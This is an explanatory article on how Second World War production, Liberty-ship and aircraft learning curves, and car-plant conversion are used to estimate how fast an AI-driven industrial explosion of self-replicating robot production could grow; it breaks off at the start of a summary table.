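# How wartime production and East Asian catch-up growth are used to estimate the speed of an AI industrial explosion

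## What is an industrial explosion, and what could a historical precedent tell us about its speed?

An industrial explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing growth in physical output once machines directed by artificial intelligence (AI) can build more machines without human labour. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar use the term in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note published by the Oxford institute Forethought and presented as rough work, shared for feedback. They discuss it alongside the "intelligence explosion", the older idea that AI systems could take over AI research and so improve themselves faster and faster.

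Nothing of the kind has ever happened, so nobody can measure how fast it goes. Writers who want a figure anyway have turned to history, above all to the conversion of car plants in the Second World War and to East Asia's rapid industrialisation, or they have calculated one from statistics on what today's factories produce. The figure matters because a head start compounds. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects a fully automated economy to double its output roughly every year, and at that pace a country that begins two years before its rival has four times the production. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.)

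### How the loop works

Economies already reinvest part of their output in factories and tools, but the supply of workers keeps their growth from exploding. Economists widely assume constant returns to scale, which means that twice as many workers with twice as many machines and buildings make about twice as much. But if the same workers get a factory twice the size, output falls well short of doubling, as 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains. Economies can use their output to build more factories, but they can't produce more workers that way. Binder estimates that people today consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out capital.

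A robot that could do a factory worker's job would change this, because a factory can make robots. Robots would dig ore, run steel mills and assemble machine tools, then use the output to build more robots and more factories. Forethought describes an array of machines spread over many factories, each making parts for other machines. Together they can reproduce the whole array, so no single robot has to copy itself.

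The loop may not need to be fully automated. Binder argues that if people must still do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could help with the remaining one. This works only if those people are able and willing to do that task.

Closing the loop makes growth fast, but doesn't by itself make it accelerate. If robots stay as hard to build as they are now, their number grows by a constant percentage each year. If they become twice as easy to build, Forethought points out, the growth rate doubles. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that a scalable AI labour force would restore increasing returns to scale, where doubling all the inputs more than doubles the output. The usual explanation is that AI workers also do research, so a larger workforce is also more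 productive. Binder uses "explosion" for steady yearly doubling with fixed technology, while Davidson and Hadshar use it for accelerating growth.

Both differ from a gain that could come earlier, when AI systems direct human workers through phones and headsets. Forethought guesses that better workers, better-run firms and office staff moving to manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold, but this gain could happen only once.

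### The main analyses

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, discussed the problem on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023 and again a year later in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He thinks the number of robots could eventually double in less than a year, and then in months. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates that converted car factories could raise production to a billion robots within five years, though he adds that it could take much longer. In March 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, published *GATE*, a simulation in which investment in AI raises output and the extra output pays for more investment. Forethought estimated in May 2025 that robots would initially take about a year to double. In April 2026, Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, also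 for Epoch AI, asked how quickly robot output could rise if demand suddenly jumped. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, published his article in August 2026. The technical work behind it is his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, whose first part he revised in May 2026.

### What exactly doubles

These writers all describe something doubling, but not always the same thing. Suppose a country has one million working robots, each worth $50,000, and $1 trillion of other physical capital, meaning the factories, machines, buildings and infrastructure used in production. It makes 100,000 robots in the first year, and its annual robot production doubles every year after that. For simplicity, nothing wears out and nobody builds any other capital.

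| Year | Robots made that year | Robots in existence at year's end | All physical capital at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1,000,000 | $1,050 billion |
| 1 | 100,000 | 1,100,000 | $1,055 billion |
| 2 | 200,000 | 1,300,000 | $1,065 billion |
| 3 | 400,000 | 1,700,000 | $1,085 billion |
| 4 | 800,000 | 2,500,000 | $1,125 billion |

The output doubling time, which is how long yearly robot production takes to double, is one year. The robot doubling time, which is how long the total stock of robots takes to double, is more than three years at first, because the country starts with a million older machines. Physical capital has grown by only 7% after four years, so the country is far from an industrial explosion even though its robot industry is booming.

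The stock can also grow faster than output. A country with 100,000 robots and a plant that makes 100,000 a year doubles its stock in a year with no growth in output. If output keeps doubling for long enough, the new machines far outnumber the old ones and the two growth rates converge.

The real figures differ just as widely. Denain and Rivière measure yearly output. They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that this number was doubling every six months, a pace they call anomalous because the base is so small and few buyers yet put the machines to productive work. Output of robotic arms, at about 570,000 a year, was doubling only about every eight years. Forethought measures the stock of robots and other machines that do physical work, and estimates that its most recent doubling took six years. Shulman uses a broader measure, the time a set of computers,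 robots, factories and supporting equipment takes to produce another set equal to itself.

Binder measures the physical output of the entire economy. He does not convert it to gross domestic product (GDP), the money value of what an economy produces, because goods would become so much cheaper in an industrial explosion that their prices would no longer be a reliable basis for calculating it. *GATE* models output as GDP. It also treats manual and mental labour tasks alike, so its "digital workers" are not a count of robots.

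### Two formulas

Historians' production figures usually come as yearly totals, and the handiest summary of them is the annual production multiplier, *m*: this year's output divided by last year's. After *t* years at a constant multiplier, output has grown by a factor of *m* raised to the power *t*. Setting that factor equal to 2 gives

**output doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln *m***

where ln is the natural logarithm. American fighter-plane production in the Second World War reached a multiplier of 2.8, by Denain and Rivière's reckoning, which means doubling in about 8 months. With a multiplier of 1.10 output doubles in about 7 years. The 80,000 Hours article reports a result from Epoch AI in which a general-purpose robot costing under $10,000, put into a standard growth model, yields growth of 30% a year; that is a multiplier of 1.30 and a doubling in 2.6 years.

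This formula describes a ramp without explaining it. For a loop in which capital makes more capital, the useful expression is

**growth rate of capital = reinvestment share × (output / capital) − depreciation**

The reinvestment share is the part of output that goes into building new capital and replacing what has worn out, and depreciation is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. If machines and buildings worth $2 make $1 of new capital a year, all of it is reinvested, and nothing wears out, capital grows at 50% a year. It doubles in ln 2 divided by 0.5, or about 1.4 years, if every new machine starts work as soon as it is finished. Doubling takes 1.7 years if new machines sit idle until the end of each year, and 2 years if they never help build more capital. So part of the disagreement between published figures can come from how an author treats compounding.

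Growth depends heavily on the share of output reinvested. With half of output reinvested, the $2 of capital grows at 25% a year and doubles in 2.8 years. If a tenth of the capital also wears out each year, growth falls to 15% and doubling takes 4.6 years. With a fifth reinvested and 7% wear, growth is 3% and doubling takes 23 years, close to the few decades that Binder gives for physical output today. The machines are equally productive in every case. A present-day economy couldn't reach the 1.4-year figure just by saving more, because it would run out of people to staff the new machines and its output per dollar of capital would fall. The formula gives fast growth only when machines also supply the labour.

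People sometimes confuse payback time with doubling time. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman observed that a $50,000 robot doing a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of factory work a year would pay for itself in months. His host objected that this was a financial return, and Shulman agreed that the physical return would diverge from it. A robot's price today covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads the cost of the building over ten years or so. A system that doubles every year has to cover the whole factory out of one year's production, which can raise that part of the cost tenfold. Shulman expects cheaper designs, larger scale and AI supervision to make up for the increase. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he gave the example of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, which in 2022 had revenue of about $70 billion and plant and equipment worth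 about $100 billion, so even a full year's revenue, with nothing spent on wages or materials, would not have paid for a second set of plant and equipment.

### What a past ramp can be evidence about

A story about a factory that grew very fast may bear on several separate questions, and it's easy to draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Some cases involve conversion, which means switching an existing factory to a different product. Shulman cites American industry's wartime switch to military production when he proposes converting car plants to make robots. Modern conversions can be quick. Denain and Rivière note that Ford changed its Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. But conversion requires existing plants, so once every suitable car factory makes robots, growth has to come from elsewhere.

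Greenfield construction means building a factory from nothing on a new site. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months, and Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is achievable in China when cost is not a constraint, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Long building times slow the feedback loop because capital tied up in an unfinished plant produces nothing.

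Other precedents concern cost. A learning curve, also called an experience curve, is the fall in cost or labour per unit as total production accumulates. Todd gives a 20% fall for each doubling of total solar production and a range of 5% to 40% for other industries. At 20%, a product costs 80% as much after one doubling, 64% after two and about half after three. Halving the cost takes more than thirteen doublings at 5% and fewer than one and a half at 40%, so a forecast depends heavily on which industry it copies. A learning curve relates cost to the amount produced, so the forecaster must separately estimate how quickly production will accumulate. Learning curves matter mainly for acceleration, because each dollar of capital yields more robots as they get cheaper to make.

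East Asia's record is another kind of evidence, about how fast a whole economy can accumulate capital. The region's best-known cases are examples of catch-up growth, in which a poorer economy adopts existing technology and builds up capital quickly. They are evidence on how much of its output a society will reinvest and what happens when it does. We can't use them to estimate how long it takes to convert a factory to tank production, or use such conversions to estimate national saving.

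All of these are observations of what people achieved. The alternative is to calculate a rate from the productivity of existing capital, using the second formula or a more elaborate version of it. The analyses divide roughly as follows.

| Analysis | What grows | Where the pace comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman, Dwarkesh Podcast | Robots, computers and the factories behind them | Payback times, adjusted for the cost of building fast; wartime conversion as an illustration |
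| Todd | Number of robots | Car-plant conversion and learning curves, plus a guess that superintelligent AI would speed a scale-up 2 to 10 times |
| *GATE* | Output of the whole economy | An economic model in which expanding capital quickly costs extra |
| Forethought | Stock of robots and similar machines | Output per dollar of capital in US manufacturing; payback time of a humanoid robot |
| Denain and Rivière | Yearly output of each kind of robot | Past demand shocks, checked against factory and component limits |
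| Binder | Physical output of the whole economy | Input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other |

Only Denain and Rivière base their forecast mainly on a reference class, a set of past cases judged similar enough to forecast from. They then make a separate estimate from factory building times and parts supplies, which for humanoid robots is lower than the historical one.

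Past ramps have an advantage over calculations because their numbers already include every delay people met, such as late machine tools, untrained workers and steel shortages. A calculation includes only the delays its author thought of. But no past ramp contains the loop of robots building more robots. Wartime plants made tanks and aircraft, which don't build more plants, and people did the work throughout. Denain and Rivière mostly set the loop aside, arguing that its effect would arrive only after many capable robots were at work, so their rates suit the first few years.

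In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder says his estimate of yearly doubling is for an economy whose equipment has been chosen for fast growth, rather than one using the equipment around today. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool plants to double every year, and he expects its first doubling to take several years.

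## How fast did wartime factories and shipyards expand, and why?

American factories made about 2,100 military aircraft in 1939 and about 96,000 in 1944. When President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes in May 1940, the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to build them, according to *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023), a study of the wartime aircraft industry.

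The government paid for the expansion. Its purchases rose from 9% of GDP at the start of the war to 44% in 1945, by Ilzetzki's figures, and fell back to 16% by 1948. Military spending accounted for nearly all of the rise, growing from around 2% of GDP in 1940 to more than a third at its peak. Aircraft were the largest item in the military budget, and spending on them peaked at the equivalent of a tenth of prewar GDP.

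The table gives official counts, rounded, with the annual production multiplier for aircraft.

| Year | Military aircraft | Multiplier | Tanks | Passenger cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,100 | – | – | 2.9 million |
| 1940 | 6,000 | 2.9 | about 300 | 3.7 million |
| 1941 | 19,000 | 3.2 | 4,100 | 3.8 million |
| 1942 | 48,000 | 2.5 | 25,000 | 220,000 |
| 1943 | 86,000 | 1.8 | 29,500 | 139 |
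| 1944 | 96,000 | 1.1 | 17,600 | 610 |

Aircraft output grew 3.2-fold in 1941, doubling about every seven months. By 1943 doubling took fourteen months, and at the 1944 rate it would have taken six years. Counting aircraft overstates the slowdown, because the factories were switching to heavy bombers. Measured by airframe weight, output still grew by nearly half in 1944.

The later rows mostly reflect how much the armed forces still needed, rather than the limits of industry. Tank production, for example, rose sixfold in 1942 but fell by two-fifths in 1944, when the army had as many tanks as it wanted and cut its orders. The early rows give some evidence of how fast factories could expand.

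### What the car firms converted

The government ended civilian car production in February 1942, and car firms turned almost entirely to war goods. Walter Reuther, a leader of the United Auto Workers union, had already proposed in December 1940 that the industry use its idle capacity to make 500 planes a day. The manufacturers rejected the plan as impractical, saying most of their machinery was unsuited to aircraft.

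Ford's war products were mostly vehicles and engines, close to what it already made, and production could start quickly. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020), a study of wartime costs by François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer, uses records from Ford's archive. Ford made about 284,000 jeeps, 70,000 cargo trucks of one model, 21,000 tank engines of one type and 52,000 turbo-superchargers for aircraft engines. It built its first M-20 armoured cars in May 1943 and was making 400 a month by September. Jeep production began in February 1941, a year before Ford made its last civilian cars, so the switch was well under way by the time the government ordered it.

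For tanks and bombers, however, the car firms often built new plants. Chrysler broke ground for a tank factory on farmland outside Detroit in September 1940 and finished its first trial tanks the following April. This was greenfield construction, in the terms of the previous section, but Chrysler drew on its existing engineers, managers and suppliers.

The most famous case is Willow Run, a plant that Ford began building near Ypsilanti, Michigan, in the spring of 1941 to make B-24 heavy bombers on a moving line, as it did cars. The first bombers came off the line about a year and a half later, in the autumn of 1942, and the plant had finished only 56 by the end of 1942.

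Several problems delayed production of the B-24 bomber at Ford's Willow Run plant. Ford's engineers were used to making one design in enormous numbers, but the air force kept changing the B-24 in response to combat reports. Lafond and colleagues note that Ford blamed its delays on these changes. The plant was also far from where most of its workers lived, at a time when petrol and tyres were rationed, and people left about as fast as Ford could hire them. Ford's methods eventually worked. In 1944, about three years after groundbreaking, the plant completed roughly one bomber an hour, and more than 400 in its best month.

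The same car company took four months to bring one unfamiliar product, an armoured car, up to full production rate, and three years to do so for another, a bomber. Robot estimates based on car-plant conversion therefore depend a good deal on which of the two a robot resembles.

### The Liberty ships

Shipbuilding expanded over roughly the same years but from a smaller base. In September 1940, Britain sent shipbuilders to the United States with plans and authority to order sixty ships, according to Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade*. German submarines were then sinking British freighters faster than Britain could replace them. The American government adapted the British design into the Liberty ship, a plain cargo vessel meant for mass production.

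Sixteen American yards delivered 2,699 Liberty ships over four years, according to Peter Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1999). No earlier class of ship had been built in numbers close to that. Many of the yards were new. At Richmond, California, crews worked so fast that they finished some ships before the shipyard was complete.

Shipyards had usually riveted a hull together piece by piece on the way, the sloping berth from which a ship is launched. The Liberty yards welded the plates instead, because welding was quicker to teach. Each ship had nearly 600,000 feet of welded joints, and welders did about a third of the direct labour. The yards also built large sections of the ship elsewhere on the site. Steel came in at the inland end and passed through a prefabrication area, and rails or cranes carried the finished sections to the way, where crews welded them together.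 After a launch, the crew typically laid the next keel within twenty-four hours.

The first Liberty ship, the *Patrick Henry*, took 244 days from keel laying to delivery in 1941. By late 1943 the yards needed about thirty days. The fastest to launch was the *Robert E. Peary*, which a Richmond yard launched in November 1942, less than five days after laying the keel. The yard did this for publicity and had prepared much of the ship in advance.

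Labour hours fell too, though less. Leonard Rapping's 1965 article *Learning and World War II Production Functions* reports that the hours needed to build a Liberty ship fell by 55% between December 1941 and December 1944, so output per hour rose by 122%. Rapping and Thompson both describe this as about 40% a year, which is the total rise divided by three. The compound rate is about 30% a year, still far above the 2.4% that Rapping gives for the whole American economy between 1909 and 1961.

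The yards cut building time to about a sixth and labour per ship to a little under half. Building time fell further because the yards moved work off the berth into prefabrication areas, which freed the berth sooner for the next ship even when each ship took just as many hours of labour. Both measures matter in planning a fast expansion, but they depend on different things. Shorter building times come largely from having more space, cranes and people working in parallel.

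### What the shipbuilders learned

Rapping attributed the fall in labour hours mainly to learning from experience. The yards had a lot to learn because the product and methods were new, many of the workers had never built a ship, and the managers, though very successful in other industries, were new to this one. As each yard completed more ships, welders got quicker and managers found better ways to organise the work.

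The wartime learning curve became a standard example in economics. If people learn by producing, production makes an economy more efficient, and growth can lead to more growth. Ilzetzki describes the curve as one of the facts that motivated later theories of growth, which explain technical progress as a result of economic activity, while older models took it as given.

Yards that had built more ships also had more equipment, because they kept adding cranes, welding gear and prefabrication space as the programme went on. An economist without good figures for this equipment will therefore mistake the productivity gains it produced for gains from experience.

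Thompson went to the National Archives for better figures. The published version, Thompson (2001), uses contemporary records of investment in each yard and of the quality of the ships. Adding the capital data changes its estimates of the learning rate considerably. Lafond and colleagues conclude from this that earlier work had greatly overestimated learning, and that productivity rose mostly because each worker had more capital.

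Thompson also found that part of the measured improvement came from lowering quality. A ship finished in fewer hours counts as a productivity gain even if its welds are worse. Many of the welded hulls cracked in service, and a few ships broke in two, though poor steel and design also contributed.

Thompson's estimates still leave room for learning, but the case shows why gains from experience should be separated from gains from equipment when estimating the speed of an industrial explosion. Experience is a by-product of making things, while equipment must first be built with steel and machine tools that could have been used elsewhere. A calculation that already counts the growth of capital shouldn't count the gains from equipment again as learning.

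The Liberty ships play only a small, indirect part in the main estimates for AI, through the learning curves that some of those estimates assume for robots.

### Did costs fall because of experience?

Factors other than capital also make learning curves hard to interpret. Low costs can cause high production as well as result from it, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Costs also fall for reasons unrelated to how many units a factory has made, such as better machinery or ideas borrowed from another industry. In peacetime, it is very hard to separate these effects from those of experience, because production usually grows at a steady percentage rate, so cumulative production tracks time almost exactly.

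Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer saw the war as a way around this problem. The armed forces ordered tanks to meet needs at the front, with little regard to whether tanks were getting cheaper. Orders also shot up, levelled off and then collapsed, so cumulative production did not grow steadily over time, which makes its effect easier to distinguish from the effect of time itself. Production of Ford's M-20, for example, fell steeply after peaking in September 1943, yet the hours needed per vehicle kept falling.

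Their model gives the cost of a unit as

**cost = *c* × *Z*^(−*b*) × *e*^(−*at*)**

where *Z* is the number of units made so far, *t* is time and *c* is a constant. The exponent *b* measures the effect of experience: each doubling of *Z* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). The number *a* captures whatever lowers costs as time passes, regardless of how much anyone has produced. The authors estimated both from month-to-month changes, or from an early and a late figure where those were all they had, in three sets of data.

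| What they measured | Number of series | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Share of cost decline from other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit (aircraft, ships, Ford's war goods) | 152 | 14% | 33% |
| Total cost per unit of individual war goods | 523 | 4% | 60% |
| Prices in War Department contracts | 7 | 7% | 54% |

The usual method, which does not control for the passage of time, gives a 20% fall in labour hours per unit for each doubling of cumulative output, the classic figure for aircraft. Allowing for other causes reduces the estimate to 14%.

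The middle row gives less reason to hope that robots will quickly become cheap. Total costs fell by only 0.8% a month on average, while labour hours in the first dataset fell by 6.6%. Part of the difference is that the first dataset consists mostly of aircraft, which improved unusually fast. Another likely reason, illustrated by Thompson's shipyards, is that buying more machines reduces hours per unit but costs money. If costs fall by 4% per doubling, experience alone needs about eighteen doublings to halve them, compared with between four and five at 14%.

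These averages hide a lot of variation between products, and the paper warns against applying them to any one product without checking its own history. The estimates also depend on a guess about how much experience firms had before the war. For aircraft, the paper assumes that prewar production was a fifth of the wartime total, based on about 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it. Other plausible guesses raise the share of the decline due to causes other than experience, to about 70% at most. The contract-price estimate is fragile because the effect of experience disappears if each branch of the department has its own time trend.

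The version published in 2022 keeps the main conclusion, that experience and outside progress mattered roughly equally. A surge in robot production would therefore probably make robots cheaper, but a forecaster who copies the 20% curve and attributes all of it to production would overestimate how much cheaper.

### What pressure did to aircraft plants

Ilzetzki studied how aircraft plants raised output when they were already running at full capacity. He used monthly reports that manufacturers had to send to the Army Air Forces, covering 61 plants and 83 aircraft models. The reports include the hours of work that went into the last plane finished each month, so he can measure productivity in planes, while most studies can measure it only in dollars.

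The military gave big orders to the plants it expected to do well, so a plant with large orders and rising productivity may simply have been a good plant. To get around this, Ilzetzki predicted each production line's output from the output of all the other plants making the same type of aircraft, and studied how productivity responded. If the air force wanted more fighters because of losses over Europe, for example, every plant making fighters would get more orders, however well it was run.

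When demand rose by 1%, total factor productivity at the average plant rose by about a third of a percent. An earlier set of slides, Ilzetzki (2021), put the increase at 0.2%, so the estimate depends on the details of the analysis. On the larger estimate, about two-thirds of the extra output came from additional workers and machines.

Plants that began the war with their workers and machines already heavily used had 60% to 100% more productivity growth in the year after an increase in demand than plants with spare capacity. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity", and it remains the central claim of the published article, Ilzetzki (2024). A plant already near capacity can't meet a larger order by running another shift, as a plant with spare capacity can, so it has to find a better way to make planes.

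The plants did this in several ways. Before the war they had made aircraft almost by hand, to each buyer's specifications, but they switched to standard models with interchangeable parts on production lines. Within six months of a jump in demand, heavily used plants also shifted about a tenth of their production hours to feeder plants. Managers worked to reduce absenteeism and quitting.

Automated factories could copy the first two, though they would have no absenteeism to reduce. Their gains would depend on how primitive their methods were initially. The average American aircraft plant dated from 1934, and mass production was new to the industry. A humanoid robot maker that builds a few thousand machines a year may be in a similar position, but a car plant that already runs a modern assembly line has much less to gain.

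### Did mobilisation make manufacturing more productive?

The economic historian Alexander Field thinks the famous success stories give a misleading picture of American wartime manufacturing as a whole. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), he calculates that total factor productivity in the sector fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944, and by 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945. On those figures, the same amount of labour and capital produced nearly a fifth less in 1945 than in 1941.

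Wartime figures are hard to trust because bombers had no market price and the mix of products changed so much. Field therefore relies on comparing 1941 with 1948, treating both as peacetime years. Between those years, total factor productivity fell by 1.4% a year and output per hour of labour hardly grew.

The estimated decline in productivity depends on how much capital manufacturers had, since more capital with the same output means lower productivity. Field counts both privately owned plant and government-owned factories. In a reply to a symposium on his book, *The Economic Consequences of US Mobilization for the Second World War*, he suggests that this probably understates the growth in capital use, because equipment was getting newer and included more short-lived machinery. If he is right, productivity fell more steeply than he estimated.

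He attributes most of the fall to sudden changes in what factories made. Workers who knew how to build cars had to learn to build tanks, in plants laid out for other products. Shortages made things worse. In a passage quoted in a review on the history site Bunk, he describes plants standing idle for periods because materials and parts had run short or other firms were hoarding them. Rubber is the clearest case. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* explains that Japan had cut off almost all of the natural supply by April 1942, and that the United States had practically no domestic source.

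Field's account and Ilzetzki's can both be true, because Ilzetzki follows individual production lines over time, while Field looks at the entire sector, including the productivity lost when factories switched to new products. For example, if a factory's workers produced $100 of cars an hour before the war, $40 of bombers an hour just after switching, and $80 within two years, productivity on the bomber line doubled but was still a fifth below the factory's prewar level.

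Field (2018) argues in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* that the United States learned little of peacetime value from mass-producing ships and aircraft, since it never again made that mix of goods. This matters less for AI, because an economy that keeps building robots would go on using what it had learned. But switching most factories to robots and machine tools would probably make an economy less productive at first, for the same reasons as in 1942, and a forecast that uses today's output per dollar of capital leaves this out.

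### Why it went so fast

If manufacturing productivity fell, it can't explain the expansion, which came mostly from using more people and machines and moving them out of civilian work. Some of the conditions that made this possible were specific to the time.

Wartime production expanded quickly partly because the Depression had left workers and factories idle. The standard estimate of American unemployment in 1940 is 14.6%, or about 9.5% if people on government relief work count as employed. But Ilzetzki cites research by Robert Gordon and Robert Krenn that finds no excess capacity left by 1941, and the country was close to full employment when it entered the war that December. Aircraft production then rose fivefold in three years. The industry and its suppliers employed about two million people at their peak in 1943, many of whom came from other industries or had not had paid jobs before.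 Idle labour therefore helps explain the start of the boom, while the closing of civilian lines such as car production explains more of the later growth.

An AI-run economy couldn't draw on a reserve like that for long either, but it might not need to if robots could supply the labour.

The rapid growth of 1942 also depended on plants and tools that firms had ordered in 1940 and 1941, partly to fill British and French contracts. The tank plant outside Detroit was already running when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and Willow Run was under construction. American sales of machine tools rose from roughly $200 million in 1939 to $775 million in 1941 and $1.3 billion in 1942, doubling about every thirteen months. Machine tools cut and shape metal, and factories use them to make other machines, including more machine tools. The industry is therefore the closest wartime example of capital that reproduces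 itself. However, people ran all of the tools, and sales fell once the war plants had what they needed.

The factories mostly built existing designs. The Liberty ship came from British plans. The B-17 bomber dated from 1934, and Lafond and colleagues note that Boeing had built only 134 of an eventual 6,981 when it largely froze the design. To keep the lines moving, the air force agreed to take standard aircraft and had separate centres make the changes that each theatre of war needed. Production suffered at Willow Run, where the design was not held steady, and robot production would suffer in the same way if designs kept improving from month to month, as those of humanoid robots do today.

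The government also financed about two-thirds of the new industrial plant built during the war, so firms could expand without risking their own money on how long the war would last. Most aircraft contracts repaid the manufacturer's costs and added a fixed fee for each plane. From March 1942, speed of delivery was the first criterion for placing orders, and price was no longer a criterion. A review board told the War Department in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". A private company deciding whether to build a robot factory has to weigh the cost of building fast against the profit from opening early. Wartime manufacturers rarely had to do this because the government carried the cost, and they expanded even though most aircraft makers earned thinner margins than before or after the war.

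## How do Carl Shulman and Benjamin Todd get from car factories to robot numbers?

Carl Shulman and Benjamin Todd both estimate that the world's car industry could make about a billion humanoid robots a year if it switched to them. They get this figure by comparing the weight of the cars the industry makes with the weight of a robot. Both mention the Second World War only to show that car companies can change products within a few years, and neither uses a production figure from the war.

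Todd's estimate isn't independent of Shulman's. When Todd posted it on the forum LessWrong in January 2025, under the title *Once robots can do physical jobs*, he said that people who had followed Shulman for years would find little new in it. Forethought in turn refers its readers to Todd for estimates.

### Shulman's billion robots

Shulman made his argument in June 2023 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He starts from a world in which AI systems have automated AI research and outperform people at almost any work on a computer. They could design machines and run factories, but they would have few robot bodies. He thinks hands would be the scarcest part. Manufacturers make few robot hands, at high cost, partly because nobody has had software good enough to control them.

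By Shulman's figures, the industrial robot industry makes hundreds of thousands of machines a year and has revenue of tens of billions of dollars, while the car industry makes more than 60 million cars a year and has revenue of more than $2 trillion. He says that if car plants were converted to make robots and produced the same total mass as they do now, they could make a billion human-sized robots a year.

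Shulman gives no weights for cars or robots, but Todd later used 1,500 kg for a car and 80 kg for a robot. At those weights, 60 million cars weigh about as much as 1.1 billion robots, so Shulman's figure requires nearly all car capacity, by weight, to be converted to robots. He grants that high-end robots are worth somewhat more per kilogram than cars, but expects savings on wages to make up the difference, because he thinks most factory wages pay for knowledge and judgement that AI would supply.

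People would have to build the first wave of robots because there would be too few robots to do the work. An AI could guide an untrained person through a skilled job by phone and headset. Shulman guesses that physical hand motions make up about 10% of work today, so a rich country could have about ten times as much manual labor if everyone else moved to manual jobs. Workers in poor countries might become five to ten times as productive, though he notes that this ignores the time needed to build tools for them.

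Shulman then imagines a robot industry ten times the size of today's car industry, making 10 billion humanoids a year. Cars account for 2–3% of the world economy, so this industry would equal up to about a third of current output. He thinks it would take less than a year for robots to do more physical work than people can.

A billion robots working around the clock put in about as many hours as four billion people on a forty-hour week. Building that many within a year would be much faster than Shulman's own precedent, the wartime conversion, which he says took several years. The converted plants would have to reach full production almost immediately, and even Ford's armoured car took four months to do so. Shulman expects AI to do better because it would manage every step with superhuman skill, but wartime production provides no evidence for or against that.

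### From payback time to doubling time

Shulman then uses prices instead of history to estimate how fast the robot industry could keep growing. In the 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he starts with computer chips, the easiest case. An advanced AI chip costs about $30,000. If it can do work for which a skilled person earns $100 an hour, it pays for itself in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of continuous running.

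Building robots quickly raises their cost, because the factory has to pay for itself sooner, and so the robots take longer to pay back. For example, a $50,000 robot that does $250,000 worth of work a year, in line with the "few hundred thousand dollars" Shulman mentioned to Patel, would pay for itself in about ten weeks. If building at full speed raised its whole cost tenfold, to $500,000, payback would take two years.

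Shulman expects costs to fall tenfold or more, which would bring payback back down to ten weeks. If costs only halved, payback would take a year, so his claim that robots would double in less than a year could hold with much smaller savings than he expects. His claim that they would later double in months depends on most of those savings.

The $250,000 is the weaker part of the argument because it is what people pay for the work now, when skilled manual workers are scarce. Once robots outnumber workers, the same work would sell for much less, and Shulman expects human manual labour to have lost its value by then. Calculating a doubling time at that stage would require knowing how much steel, machine time and robot labour it takes to build a robot and its share of a factory. Shulman says these physical quantities are what matter, but he doesn't estimate them.

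For energy, Shulman has a physical measure, the time solar panels take to generate as much energy as it took to make them, which researchers have estimated. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he put it at under a year for the leading types, and about two-thirds of a year for some thin-film panels in equatorial deserts. Building new panel factories every year would lengthen this time, but he also expects roughly another tenfold improvement in the technology, and ends up with a doubling time of about a month. He points out that solar panels cost about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s and about $1 today. Prices fell for many reasons besides lower energy use, though, so this is loose support for a tenfold fall in the energy needed to make panels.

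### Why Shulman expects later doublings to be faster

At first, the robot industry would depend on human workers, existing robot plants and converted car factories. As it grew, larger production runs would lower costs, AI would improve the designs, and engineers would choose equipment that is quick to build even if it is less efficient over ten years. Shulman thinks that with familiar kinds of robots and historically ordinary cost reductions, the doubling time would fall to months.

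He uses biology to argue that physics allows still faster growth. Some bacteria divide every 20 to 60 minutes when food is plentiful. Cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, can double in as little as 12 hours, and duckweed doubles in a couple of days. Fruit flies, which have bodies and tiny brains, can multiply a hundredfold within weeks.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, objected that larger and more complicated organisms reproduce more slowly. Human populations grow by about 4% a year at most, so an economy that has to copy mines, chip factories and power stations might take years to double. Shulman agreed that the trend is real but thinks it mostly reflects the difficulty of finding food. With unlimited feed, farmed chickens can grow far larger than wild adults in six weeks. Humans reproduce slowly partly because each child has to learn everything again, while a trained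 AI can be copied.

The chicken is only a partial answer because a farm supplies its feed, warmth and shelter, and the six weeks don't include the time it takes to build another farm or grow more grain. An automated economy would have to make everything it runs on. Cyanobacteria are a closer comparison because they gather their own energy, but they don't have to build anything like a chip factory.

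Shulman thinks a more promising objection would be that some production step takes a fixed time however much labour is available, such as growing a crystal or waiting for metal to cool. If every factory depended on such a step, adding robots wouldn't help. He hasn't found a good example and has invited people to suggest some. Wiblin thought engineers could usually switch materials or run more batches at once.

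Chip factories take years to build. Shulman says chip companies hold back from expanding because demand may fall short and because they struggle to hire and train skilled staff. He argues that neither problem would hold them back if demand were certain and plenty of AIs could work as engineers. He adds that some makers of complex products have expanded by 30% or 50% a year for many years. These rates imply doubling every 1.7 to 2.6 years, and they are the closest he comes in either interview to giving a historical growth rate for industry.

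The main steps rest on quite different kinds of evidence.

| Step | Shulman's figures | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
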